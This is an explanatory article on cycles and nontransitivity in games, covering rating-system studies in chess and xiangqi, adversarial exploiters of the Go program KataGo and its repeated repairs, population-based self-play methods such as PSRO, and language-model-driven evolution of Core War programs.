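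The theorem also gives a rough check of the shape in tic-tac-toe. Among strategies that look a given number of moves ahead, the guaranteed minimum loop length drops quickly as that number rises. The calculation covers all such strategies, not just a sample. However, a falling minimum does not prove that the actual loops get shorter.

### The test on sampled programs

Tic-tac-toe has around 10^567 strategies that behave differently, far too many to tabulate, so Czarnecki and colleagues built a sample of 2,000 programs for each board game. Most used alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead (from none to nine), and nearly half of the 2,000 were designed to lose. Others used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing out simulated games, with 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations. They made 50 versions of each setting with different random seeds. Every pair of programs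 played twice, swapping sides. After removing programs with identical results, they had about 1,000 per game on average.

| Game | Cluster sizes from weak to strong play |
|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, and a version where making a line loses | Small, large, small |
| Connect Four | Small, large, small |
| Hex (3×3) | Small, large, small |
| Go and Quoridor (3×3 and 4×4) | Small, large, small |
| StarCraft II (programs from AlphaStar's training) | Small, large, small |
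| Blotto, Kuhn poker | Keep growing |
| Disc game | No ranking, only loops |
| Elo game | No loops |

The last two games are artificial. In the disc game, each strategy is a point in a circle and beats the strategies up to half a turn away in one direction. In the Elo game, each strategy has a single rating, and these ratings determine every result.

Blotto is cyclic even among its best strategies. Each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and wins a field by placing more units there. An even split of 2-2-2-2-2 loses to 3-3-3-1-0, which loses to 0-4-4-1-1, which loses to the even split. Every fixed division loses to some other, so good play means randomizing over many of them. The theoretical guarantee of an unbeaten strategy does not apply to Blotto, because both players choose at once, or to Kuhn poker, because players hold hidden cards.

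A choice made before play can also create a cycle in a game of chance. *Optimal Play, Nontransitivity, and Nash Equilibria in Dice Bingo* (2026) describes sets of three bingo boards that beat each other in a loop, even though both players see the same dice rolls and each follows the strategy that is best when playing alone. These loops come from the boards themselves, so better play would not remove them.

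### How large a training population has to be

If loops are common among strategies of middling strength, a learning program can get stuck there. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their tables of results. They started with a population of the k weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a strategy that beat the current population on average. If several qualified, they chose the weakest to avoid making the problem too easy.

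In the six-strategy game, suppose the population has one member, Rock. Ace, Paper and Trick all beat it, and Trick is the weakest of the three. The next-weakest strategies that beat Trick are Paper and Scissors, and either one leads back to Rock without reaching Ace. If the population has two members and newcomers cannot already be in it, the process does reach Ace. For example, when the population is Paper and Scissors, Rock beats one and loses to the other, so only Ace comes out ahead.

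In the sampled games, small populations cycled. Larger ones got stronger before they too got stuck in cycles, and above some critical size, populations converged on the best strategies in almost every experiment. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in the Elo game. These results support the case for training against varied opponents. The critical size is hard to know in advance, because calculating it exactly requires searching the whole game, which would already reveal the best strategy.

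### Other explanations for the shape

The weakest part of the evidence is the sampling. The programs differ in search depth and random seed. Depth determines their ranking, so any variety in style has to come from the seeds. But in many of the programs, the seed only decides which random move to make when the search has not reached the end of the game. Fifty such programs with the same depth are about equally strong, and each plays deterministically, so the result between any two is rather like a single coip flip that stays fixed in every rematch. If every result were decided by a coin flip, a quarter of all triples would form loops. Once the search is deep enough to solve these small games, random moves matter little, and the loops should disappear. Random moves could therefore produce at least part of the bulge without any real difference in style.

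An appendix to the same paper makes this worry more serious. Czarnecki and colleagues draw each strategy's strength from a bell curve, set each payoff to the difference in strength plus independent noise, and get the same spinning-top shape. Most strategies fall near the middle of the curve, where they have many close rivals and a little noise is enough to reverse results between them. Czarnecki and colleagues offer this as a possible model of real games. But we would then expect the shape in almost any contest where results are noisy and most strengths are near the average, so we learn little about styles from finding it.

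The StarCraft II results have a different problem. They come from about 900 programs that DeepMind produced while training AlphaStar, its StarCraft player. Later programs trained to beat earlier ones, which could not adapt in return, so the early ones look designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues say the shape they found may reflect AlphaStar's training more than the game.

One of the paper's examples avoids sampling. In a simple invented game, players take turns to flip a bit, leave it alone, or end the game by naming its value, which both can see. With three turns each, there are only 161 strategies, so the analysis could include all of them. The result looks like a spinning top, and the largest cluster contains 40 strategies. The shape is therefore not always a product of sampling, but this example doesn't establish whether that is true of chess. The test also used tiny boards for Go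 and did not include chess.

### Chess and xiangqi between people

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) studied human games, partly because weakened chess programs imitate weak human players poorly. They collected over a billion games from the online servers Lichess and FICS but analyzed far fewer, because they sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month, or about 1.4 million per year.

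A person's chess strategy is too complicated to write down, so Sanjaya and colleagues treated each narrow band of ratings as one strategy. The payoff of one band against another is the average result of games between players from the two bands, with each colour counted equally. If the sample contained no such games, they used the result that the ratings predict.

Sanjaya and colleagues found a spinning top in every year from 2013 to 2020. The clusters were never much larger than 50, and simulated training converged with populations of 50 or more. The largest clusters and the most loops were at ratings of 1300 to 1700. Players often complain of getting stuck at these ratings, and the researchers suggest this is because players there meet so many styles that can counter their own.

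These results probably don't reflect playing styles. Each rating band contains both attacking and cautious players, and averaging over them hides any loop among their styles. Chance can also create loops among the bands. If two bands are 20 points apart and play 100 games, the stronger band should win about 53 percent, but the weaker one will win more games than the stronger more than a quarter of the time. The method counts each of these reversals as a real result.

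Filling gaps in the data with predictions from ratings adds to the problem, because these predictions are perfectly transitive and cannot form loops among themselves. Gaps are most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so the method tends to find fewer loops there even if chess is equally transitive at every level. The peak at 1300 to 1700 is where most of the players are. This fits the explanation about getting stuck, but we would also expect it if the method finds more loops where it has more data.

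In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found a spinning top. They used just over 10,000 games from the website PlayOK. With 50 rating bands, for instance, that would be about eight games per pair of bands, so noise is an even bigger concern than in chess.

Li and colleagues also report a loop among three versions of a xiangqi program from successive stages of self-play. The first beat the second with a probability of 0.62, the second beat the third with 0.54, and the third beat the first with 0.63 (the text misnames the players in the last pairing). This is better evidence than a loop among rating bands, because the programs are actual strategies. But the loop depends on the 0.54 result, and each pair played as few as 100 games. In 100 games between equal players, a given side would score 54 or more about a quarter of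 the time.

JiangJun trained against a population of earlier versions of itself. When its developers trained an opponent specifically to beat it, the opponent won 8 percent of games, compared with 26 percent against a standard self-play program. We would expect this if the population covered more styles, but JiangJun was also stronger, beating the standard program 85 percent of the time.

### Transitive but not additive

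Bertrand and colleagues take a different view, which is that most real games have a clear order of players and that Elo ratings fail mainly because the margins do not add up. They give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The log-odds that player i beats player j are then

v_i v_j (u_i − u_j)

If every v is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite and there are no loops. A consistent player reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, while an inconsistent player has closer results against everyone.

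Suppose Anna has strength 3 and consistency 0.25, Ben has strength 2 and consistency 1, and Carl has strength 0 and consistency 1. Anna beats Ben 56 percent of the time and Carl 68 percent, while Ben beats Carl 88 percent. Anna is the favourite against both, and the two-number model correctly ranks her first. Elo would rank Ben first because his average win rate is higher, at 66 percent to Anna's 62.

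The general version of the model adds several such components, at most one of which can be transitive. Bertrand and colleagues call a game transitive if its largest component is transitive. By this standard, the sampled Go and AlphaStar tables from Czarnecki and colleagues are transitive, while Blotto and Kuhn poker are cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues also hid a fifth of the results in each table and used their model to predict them. On average, it predicted them better than Elo did, and better than an earlier extension of Elo that uses more numbers per player.

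The human chess data came from 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players, one rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. To limit noise, the analysis included only pairs who had played each other many times. Among pairs with more than 80 games, the main component was fully transitive. StarCraft II was less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

This is better evidence than the rating bands because the strategies are individual players with long records against each other. But it comes from the top of the rating scale, where the spinning-top hypothesis also predicts few loops, so it does not contradict that hypothesis. Also, few pairs of players meet 80 times, and a loop of three can be detected only if all three pairs have met. The disagreement about chess is over mid-level players, and a comparable test would need many repeated games between the same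 club-level opponents.

The largest recent measurement confirms that one fixed rating per player does not fully explain game results, but it leaves open whether those results contain cycles. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) examined eight sets of results, including 11.6 million chess games and 12.9 million Go games. For most sets, they fitted ratings to half the games and tested whether those ratings improved predictions for the other half, compared with an Elo-type model fitted to that other half alone. If one fixed rating per player explained everything, the ratings from the first half would not improve the predictions. They rejected the one-rating model for all eight sets, with extremely high confidence for chess and Go.

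They then compared how well each rating system predicted the next game. The table gives the average error for the four board games. Forecasting 50 percent every time would give an error of 0.693. TrueSkill, like Elo, gives each player one rating, but it also tracks how uncertain that rating is. The third system gives each player several numbers and can represent loops.

| Game | Elo | TrueSkill | System that allows loops |
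|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
| Go | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 |
| Renju | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.611 |
| Scrabble | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 |

A rating system that gives each player one number did best in all four games. Tang and colleagues attribute this to limited data, so it may not mean that loops are unimportant. A system with more numbers per player needs more games to learn them. The chess data covers 185,000 players, who could form 17 billion pairs, and fewer than one pair in a thousand can have met. In simulations with plenty of games per player, the more complex systems did better than Elo.

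Those simulations contained no loops, only transitive games whose margins are not additive. A system that allows loops can therefore outperform Elo even when there are no loops, and can do worse than Elo when loops exist but data is sparse. Tang and colleagues point out that sparse data also makes it difficult to test for loops directly, since most pairs of players have never met.

### Ratings that depend on who plays whom

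When the margins between players are not additive, a player's Elo rating depends partly on which opponents they face. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that in any such game, at least two ways of pairing the players lead to different final ratings, however many matches they play.

Suppose three players form a rock-paper-scissors loop in which the favourite wins 75 percent of the time, equivalent to a gap of 191 Elo points. If the rock and scissors players never meet, paper settles 191 points above rock, and scissors 191 above paper. The ratings then predict that scissors will beat rock 90 percent of the time, but the true figure is 25 percent. If paper and scissors are the pair that never meets, scissors is ranked last instead of first.

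This effect disappears when every pair of players meets equally often, and Tang and colleagues show that Elo then ranks players by average win rate. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that Elo's prediction errors can grow quickly when someone enters several near-copies of one program, which is easy to do by accident when comparing versions of the same software.

Chess sites usually match people with similar ratings rather than pairing all players equally, so ratings and pairings affect each other. Hamilton and colleagues connect this feedback to an earlier finding that ratings may never settle when the pairings keep adjusting to them.

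## Go: repairing a superhuman program against one exploiter after another

When an exploiter beats a Go program, developers can train the program against it. This may also help against the next exploiter, depending on how the program's weaknesses are related. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether it does on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which normally plays far better than any human.

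### Training an exploiter

KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is ahead, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The exploiter played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random play, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

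The first exploiter took advantage of how the rules scored territory. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while a few hopeless enemy stones still stood in its territory. Under the computer rules in use, those stones cancelled the territory. The exploiter won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and took 0.13 percent as much computation to train as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games.

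Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new exploiter builds a small group, gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and that estimate often collapses just one move before it loses the ring.

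This exploiter won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 82 percent at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million (50 games each). Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the exploiter took 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo, and a later estimate was 10 percent.

The exploiter is nevertheless bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter, so the results are nontransitive. Wang and colleagues looked for such a loop because it distinguishes an exploiter from a program that is simply stronger.

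People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the team studied the exploiter's games and then, without computer help, won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The exploiter itself won 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

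### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original exploiter won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day's work by one V100 graphics processor). The retrained exploiter won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

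*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after KataGo had trained with it for longer, and also tested two other defences.

**Training on attack positions.** Two new exploiters beat the KataGo network of December 2023, one by using a ring and the other by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. After this gift, KataGo needed to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented this, and an apparently dead group of the exploiter's came back to life. The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training data in February 2024. By May, the ring exploiter's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits, and the gift exploiter's from 91 percent to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a third exploiter, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75 percent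 of games against the May network. It started from an earlier exploiter and needed 293 more GPU-days, less than 1 percent of what KataGo's training had taken.

KataGo went through nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, it played 18 percent of its training games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. A new exploiter then trained against the repaired program. The repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, and training the exploiters took 5,114. At 256 visits, each repaired version soon won over 95 percent of games against the exploiter it had trained on. But the ninth exploiter still won 59 percent of games against the final version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained two exploiters that had not trained against the intermediate versions. These won 81 and 91 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096.

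KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its lead developer, David Wu, had suggested that this was why it misjudged large rings of stones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer network, which can relate distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals. Without any new training, the original exploiter won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the exploiter won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against its own style may never learn to judge rings.

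The table gives the results for newly trained exploiters. The cost column compares the computation used to train each exploiter, including the training of any earlier exploiter it started from, with the computation used to train its target.

| Target | Attack | Visits | Exploiter's wins | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
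| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last cost is so high because the transformer program had trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 28,000 for the others.

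A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may be harder to exploit. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), this design cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 percent. However, the test used 24 recorded games by the original exploiter, and KataGo's patched networks also resisted that exploiter before losing to new ones.

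### Cycle, arms race or separate holes

KataGo beat amateurs, amateurs beat the exploiter, and the exploiter beat KataGo. Patched versions of KataGo beat both amateurs and the exploiter without having to play like amateurs, so the loop doesn't mean that a repair against one opponent must create a weakness against another.

We can distinguish three possibilities by testing programs and exploiters from different rounds against each other.

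| Test | Cycle | Arms race | Separate holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old exploiter against repaired program | Wins again | Loses | Loses |
| New exploiter against older program | May lose | Wins | Wins if the hole was already there |
| Training the next exploiter | No harder | Harder each time | No harder until few holes are left |

The first test gave evidence against a cycle. With at least 16 visits, each repaired version typically beat all the earlier exploiters, not just the latest. Tseng and colleagues point out that the program's training data included games from every previous round, which probably preserved its defenses against older attacks.

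The second test also counts against a cycle. The ninth exploiter beat every earlier version of the program, and the oblong-ring exploiter beat the December 2023 network as well as its own target. If repairs had created the new weaknesses, older versions should have resisted these exploiters. The results therefore count against a reader's comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, which compares patching to squeezing a balloon, with each repair pushing the weakness somewhere else. The evidence from the gift attack is less clear, because the gift exploiter never beat the original KataGo. But Wu found that older networks also misjudged its positions, so the weakness probably predates the repairs.

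The third test gives mixed results. After 500 GPU-days of training, one exploiter that had never played the intermediate versions won over 60 percent of its games against the nine-round program at 256 visits. It reached that win rate faster than the original exploiter had against the unrepaired KataGo. But at 4,096 visits its win rate stalled at 4 percent, while the original exploiter's had reached 97 percent. The stall is weak evidence of safety, because the original exploiter made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

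Overall, the successive attacks look most like exploits of related weaknesses, though KataGo has gained some lasting resistance when it searches deeply. Most of the successful attacks are variations on the ring. A person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the rest, but KataGo seems to learn to defend against each variation separately.

A real cycle could still develop. The nine-round program is slightly weaker at ordinary Go, and the unrepaired KataGo beats it in 66 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The nine-round program beats the original exploiter, which beats the unrepaired KataGo, so these three also form a loop. Developers who always chose the winner of ordinary matches would go back to the unrepaired version, which the original exploiter can beat.

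### Average strength and worst-case strength

These results seem to conflict with the expectation that cycles become rarer at high skill, and Wang and colleagues present them that way. The conflict depends partly on which cycles we count. The spinning-top hypothesis is mainly about cycles among players of similar strength and allows for upsets, while this cycle includes both a novice-level exploiter and a superhuman program. The results do show that a superhuman program can lose to a weak opponent.

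One explanation is that KataGo is still far from perfect play. A perfect player cannot be part of a cycle in which each strategy beats the next, so better play would eventually remove the weakness. Some evidence fits this. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on ten positions where it had made a losing move, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. In Tseng and colleagues' tests, the ring and gift attacks never worked on boards smaller than 11×11, and Wu considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved.

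The other explanation is that average strength and worst-case strength are different quantities. In a payoff matrix, a strategy's average strength is the mean of its row, and its worst-case strength is the lowest entry in the row. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and there are 100 opponents. A program that beats 99 of them and always loses to the other averages 0.98, with a worst case of −1. A program that beats 80 and breaks even with the other 20 averages 0.8, but its worst case is 0.

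Game theorists measure a strategy's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent earns against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go. A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound, since a better one may exist.

The two explanations are compatible, because perfect play would have the best possible worst case. They differ over whether better ordinary play steadily removes weaknesses before a program reaches perfection. Tseng and colleagues found that as the transformer program trained and got stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original exploiter, as did a convolutional program they trained for comparison. More search doesn't reliably remove such weaknesses either. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move in all five. The second explanation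 therefore fits better over the range tested so far.

### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The KataGo project has since released stronger networks, including a large one in April 2026. It is unclear how well these would resist newly trained exploiters, and the more recent evidence is mostly about strength in ordinary play.

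In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against KataGo but won the next two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). The terms favoured Shin, who received a two-stone handicap and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). Shin apparently won by ordinary play, so the match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human is around two stones under those conditions, but it provides little evidence of how KataGo performs in the worst case.

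A month later Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said in a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that his method is to play messy moves that the program follows until it collapses. This sounds like the ring attack, and the human expert on Wang and colleagues' team had won with a nine-stone handicap years earlier. Ke may have been describing that older result, so his remark is weak evidence that the attack still works on the 2026 networks.

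## Core War: training each new program to beat its predecessors

The repaired versions of KataGo trained partly on games from earlier rounds, and some training methods require each new program to face its predecessors. In January 2026, researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI published a test of such a method on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other. The method is meant to avoid a weakness of plain self-play that is easiest to see in a much simpler game.

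### How self-play goes round in circles

In the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues used to study self-play in 2019, every point in a disc is a strategy. A strategy at the point (v₁, v₂) earns

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against a strategy at (w₁, w₂). This equals the product of their distances from the centre, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first to the second. Each strategy therefore beats those up to half a turn anticlockwise from it, by most at a quarter turn, and loses to those on the other side. The strategy at the centre ties with all the others.

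Suppose a program starts at the edge of a disc of radius 1 and trains only against its own latest version. The move that gains most is always at right angles to the line from the centre to the opponent. Since the opponent is a copy of the program, this takes the program clockwise around the centre. If each round moves it 30 degrees along the edge, it gets these results:

| Version | Degrees from start | Against its predecessor | Against the original |
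|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 90 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 6 | 180 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 270 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 12 | 360 | +0.5 | 0 |

Each version beats the one before it, but the twelfth is identical to the original. Simple learning rules produce the same circling in rock-paper-scissors. The cycle can stay hidden at first because the first five versions lie within half a turn of the original, so each beats all its predecessors, as in an arms race. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a set of strategies in the disc game has a clear order unless the shape they enclose contains the centre. Testing a program only against its most recent predecessors can therefore miss a cycle that tests against older versions would reveal.

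Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that any zero-sum game in which both players choose from the same finite list of strategies is a sum of disc games. Each strategy has a position in each of several discs, and its payoff against an opponent is the sum of its payoffs in the individual discs. Disc games can also represent rankings, because the margins between strategies add up if the strategies lie along a straight line.

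Self-play works well when the ranking dominates, because it keeps supplying opponents of equal strength. A program learns almost nothing from replaying an opponent it already beats 99.9 percent of the time. *PillagerBench* (2025), a test of language-model agents in team games within Minecraft, found that self-play helped in one game and hurt in another. The agent played 20 episodes against a copy of itself and then faced built-in opponents. In a game where the opponent's strategy makes little difference, its average margin improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In a game where the opponent's strategy matters a lot, the margin fell from 3 to −5.2 after all 20. Each result comes from only three runs, but the pattern is what we would expect if the agent was learning to beat its own style.

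### Keeping a population of opponents

Population-based training is the usual remedy, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a family of methods that dates from 2017, carry it out in four steps:

1. Play every member of the population against every other and record the results in a payoff matrix.
2. Choose a mix of members to train against, for example the Nash equilibrium of that matrix.
3. Train a new program to be a best response to the mix. The training procedure is the "oracle".
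4. Add the new program to the population and repeat.

Suppose the population starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so the new equilibrium is all paper. The next response is scissors. Plain self-play would now return to rock, but PSRO has kept rock and paper, so the equilibrium is an equal mix of all three. No strategy earns more than zero against this mix, so the process stops. If the game has a clear best strategy at each stage, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that strategy, and the method reduces to self-play.

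To measure progress in such a game, Balduzzi and colleagues compare whole populations instead of individual programs. Let A_ij be the payoff of member i of population P against member j of population Q. One player picks a member of P and the other picks a member of Q, and at equilibrium they use the mixes p and q. The relative population performance is the payoff to the first player:

v(P, Q) = Σ_ij A_ij p_i q_j

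For example, let P contain rock and paper and let Q contain all three shapes. A player choosing from P does best by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and an opponent choosing from Q does best by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors a third. The performance of P is then −1/3. Adding scissors to P raises it to zero, although neither rock nor paper has improved. Adding a member can never lower a population's performance, so progress accumulates at the population level. If a single rating for each member decides the game, the measure compares the best member of each population.

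Designers can also use fictitious self-play, which gives all past versions equal weight. This avoids cycles, but many of the games are against opponents that the program already beats easily. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a prioritized version, which weights each opponent by a function of the program's chance x of beating it. If the program beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time, the weight (1 − x)² gives them 1, 23 and 76 percent of the games, so training concentrates on the hardest. The weight x(1 − x) gives them 21, 58 and 21 percent, which favours evenly matched games.

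Keeping old opponents in training doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a program learned the card game Big 2 slightly better by playing against its current version than against a mix of past ones. It won 43.5 percent of games against the strongest scripted opponent, compared with 40.6 percent when trained on the mix. This is probably because training was limited, and games against old versions used up part of it on mistakes the program had already learned to punish. However, all three test opponents were fixed scripts, so the result is little evidence of how either program would do against a trained exploiter.

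### Rectified Nash response

Responding to the equilibrium can stop training too early in the disc game. Once the population surrounds the centre, some mix of its members plays exactly like the centre, which nothing can beat. Training then stops, even if all the members are near the centre and win only by small margins.

Three strategies spaced evenly around the edge of the disc form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each beats the next by 0.87. If the three are moved to half that distance from the centre, the margin falls to 0.22. The relative performance of the two populations is zero, because each can guarantee a tie, but the outer population is better at exploiting predictable play. Against an opponent that always plays the outer rock, the outer paper wins by 0.87 and the inner paper by only 0.43.

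Balduzzi and colleagues designed rectified Nash response to keep pushing outwards:

1. Find the equilibrium mix of the current population.
2. Take each member that has a positive share in the mix and list the members it beats or ties.
3. Train a copy of that member against only those opponents, weighted by their shares.
4. Add all the new copies to the population and repeat.

It seems odd to train a program against opponents that it already beats. In the disc game, though, training rock against scissors moves it away from the centre, while training it against paper moves it inwards and makes it more like scissors. Training on weaknesses would make the population shrink and lose its variety. The quantity that rectified Nash response increases is what Balduzzi and colleagues call effective diversity:

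d(P) = Σ_ij max(A_ij, 0) p_i p_j

where p is now the equilibrium mix within P. It is 0.29 for the outer three strategies, 0.07 for the inner three and zero for any population with one dominant member.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the methods on Blotto, with 10 units and 3 fields, and on a continuous relative of it, giving each method the same amount of training. Rectified Nash response did best in both games. Responding to the equilibrium and responding to an equal mix performed about equally, and self-play came last. The comparison was partly unfair to self-play, which entered only its final program while the others entered whole populations. When the researchers kept all the versions from self-play, it was still last in the continuous game but slightly beat the two simpler population methods in Blotto. Much of the benefit in Blotto apparently came from keeping old programs, regardless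 of what they had trained against.

Rectified Nash response can also go wrong. If every program has some narrow flaw that only one trick exploits, the method will keep finding tricks and accumulate many specialists.

### Core War and Digital Red Queen

In Core War, a game from 1984, players write programs called warriors in Redcode, a language modelled on assembly code. A simulator places the warriors at random positions in a circular memory of 8,000 cells and executes one instruction from each in turn. Code and data share the same memory, so warriors can overwrite each other. For example, a warrior can write a DAT instruction, which kills any process that executes it, into an opponent's path. Some warriors scatter these "bombs" widely, some copy themselves throughout memory, and others scan for the enemy before they attack. A warrior can run many processes at once and survives as long as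 one of them does.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve warriors over many rounds. It starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t, it searches for a warrior that does as well as possible in battles containing all the earlier champions, w₀ to w_{t−1}. The best warrior found becomes w_t, and the earlier champions stay unchanged.

A battle of N warriors over T time steps distributes N points. At each step, the surviving warriors share N/T points equally. If A_i(τ) is 1 while warrior i is alive at step τ and 0 afterwards, its fitness is

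F_i = Σ_τ (N/T) · A_i(τ) / Σ_j A_j(τ)

If one warrior kills another a quarter of the way through a battle, they split the points for that quarter equally, so the loser gets 2 × ¼ × ½ = 0.25 and the winner gets the remaining 1.75. If both survive to the end, each gets 1. A warrior therefore scores more by staying alive and by killing its opponent early. Kumar and colleagues ran battles for up to 80,000 steps and averaged the results over 20 random placements.

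Within each round, Kumar and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a search method that keeps a varied collection of candidates. It sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps only the best warrior in each cell. The method picks a warrior from the grid and has the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, rewrite it. The new version replaces the warrior in its cell if it scores higher. The model's prompt contains the code and a short manual but not the battle results, so those results affect the search only by determining which warriors are kept. When they replaced the grid with a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

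Digital Red Queen is simpler than PSRO. It doesn't compute an equilibrium, and the newcomer fights all the old champions in the same battle. A warrior could therefore score well by outlasting opponents that destroy each other, even if it couldn't beat each of them one-on-one.

### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 search steps per target. For comparison, a warrior the language model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7 percent of them on average.

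| Evolved warriors | Human warriors they beat | Human warriors they beat or tied |
|---|---|---|
| All the specialists together | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One specialist, on average | – | 27.9% |

The first row counts a human warrior if at least one specialist beat or tied it. The gap between the two rows suggests that each specialist had mostly learned to handle its own target. But the high collective score is less impressive given that the specialists had 294 chances at each opponent. If 20 warriors each beat or tied 27.9 percent of opponents independently, only about one opponent in 700 would beat all 20. A defender who could run only one warrior, without knowing the opponent in advance, would score 27.9 percent.

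In the main experiment, Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 independent runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They scored the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors and defined a champion's generality as the share it beat or tied. They also varied the number of recent champions each new warrior had to face, from one to ten.

The evolved warriors' average generality rose over the rounds. One of them, a selected example and not an average, beat 80 percent of the human warriors and tied with another 4 percent. The human warriors stayed fixed, like the stored samples in a biologist's time-shift experiment, so the improvement against them shows that ability accumulated. Despite the method's name, this is closer to an arms race than to red-queen dynamics.

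Generality also rose when each new warrior faced only the latest champion, which is the simplest form of self-play. That could not happen in the disc game, where every strategy has the same average result against an even spread of opponents, so Core War must have a substantial transitive component, at least among the warriors that this search finds. But every round started its search from all the earlier champions, so even these runs could reuse old code. A late champion also has more rounds of evolution behind it than a single-round specialist, so some of its advantage may come from longer search rather than from the changing opponents.

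### Fewer loops and weak convergence

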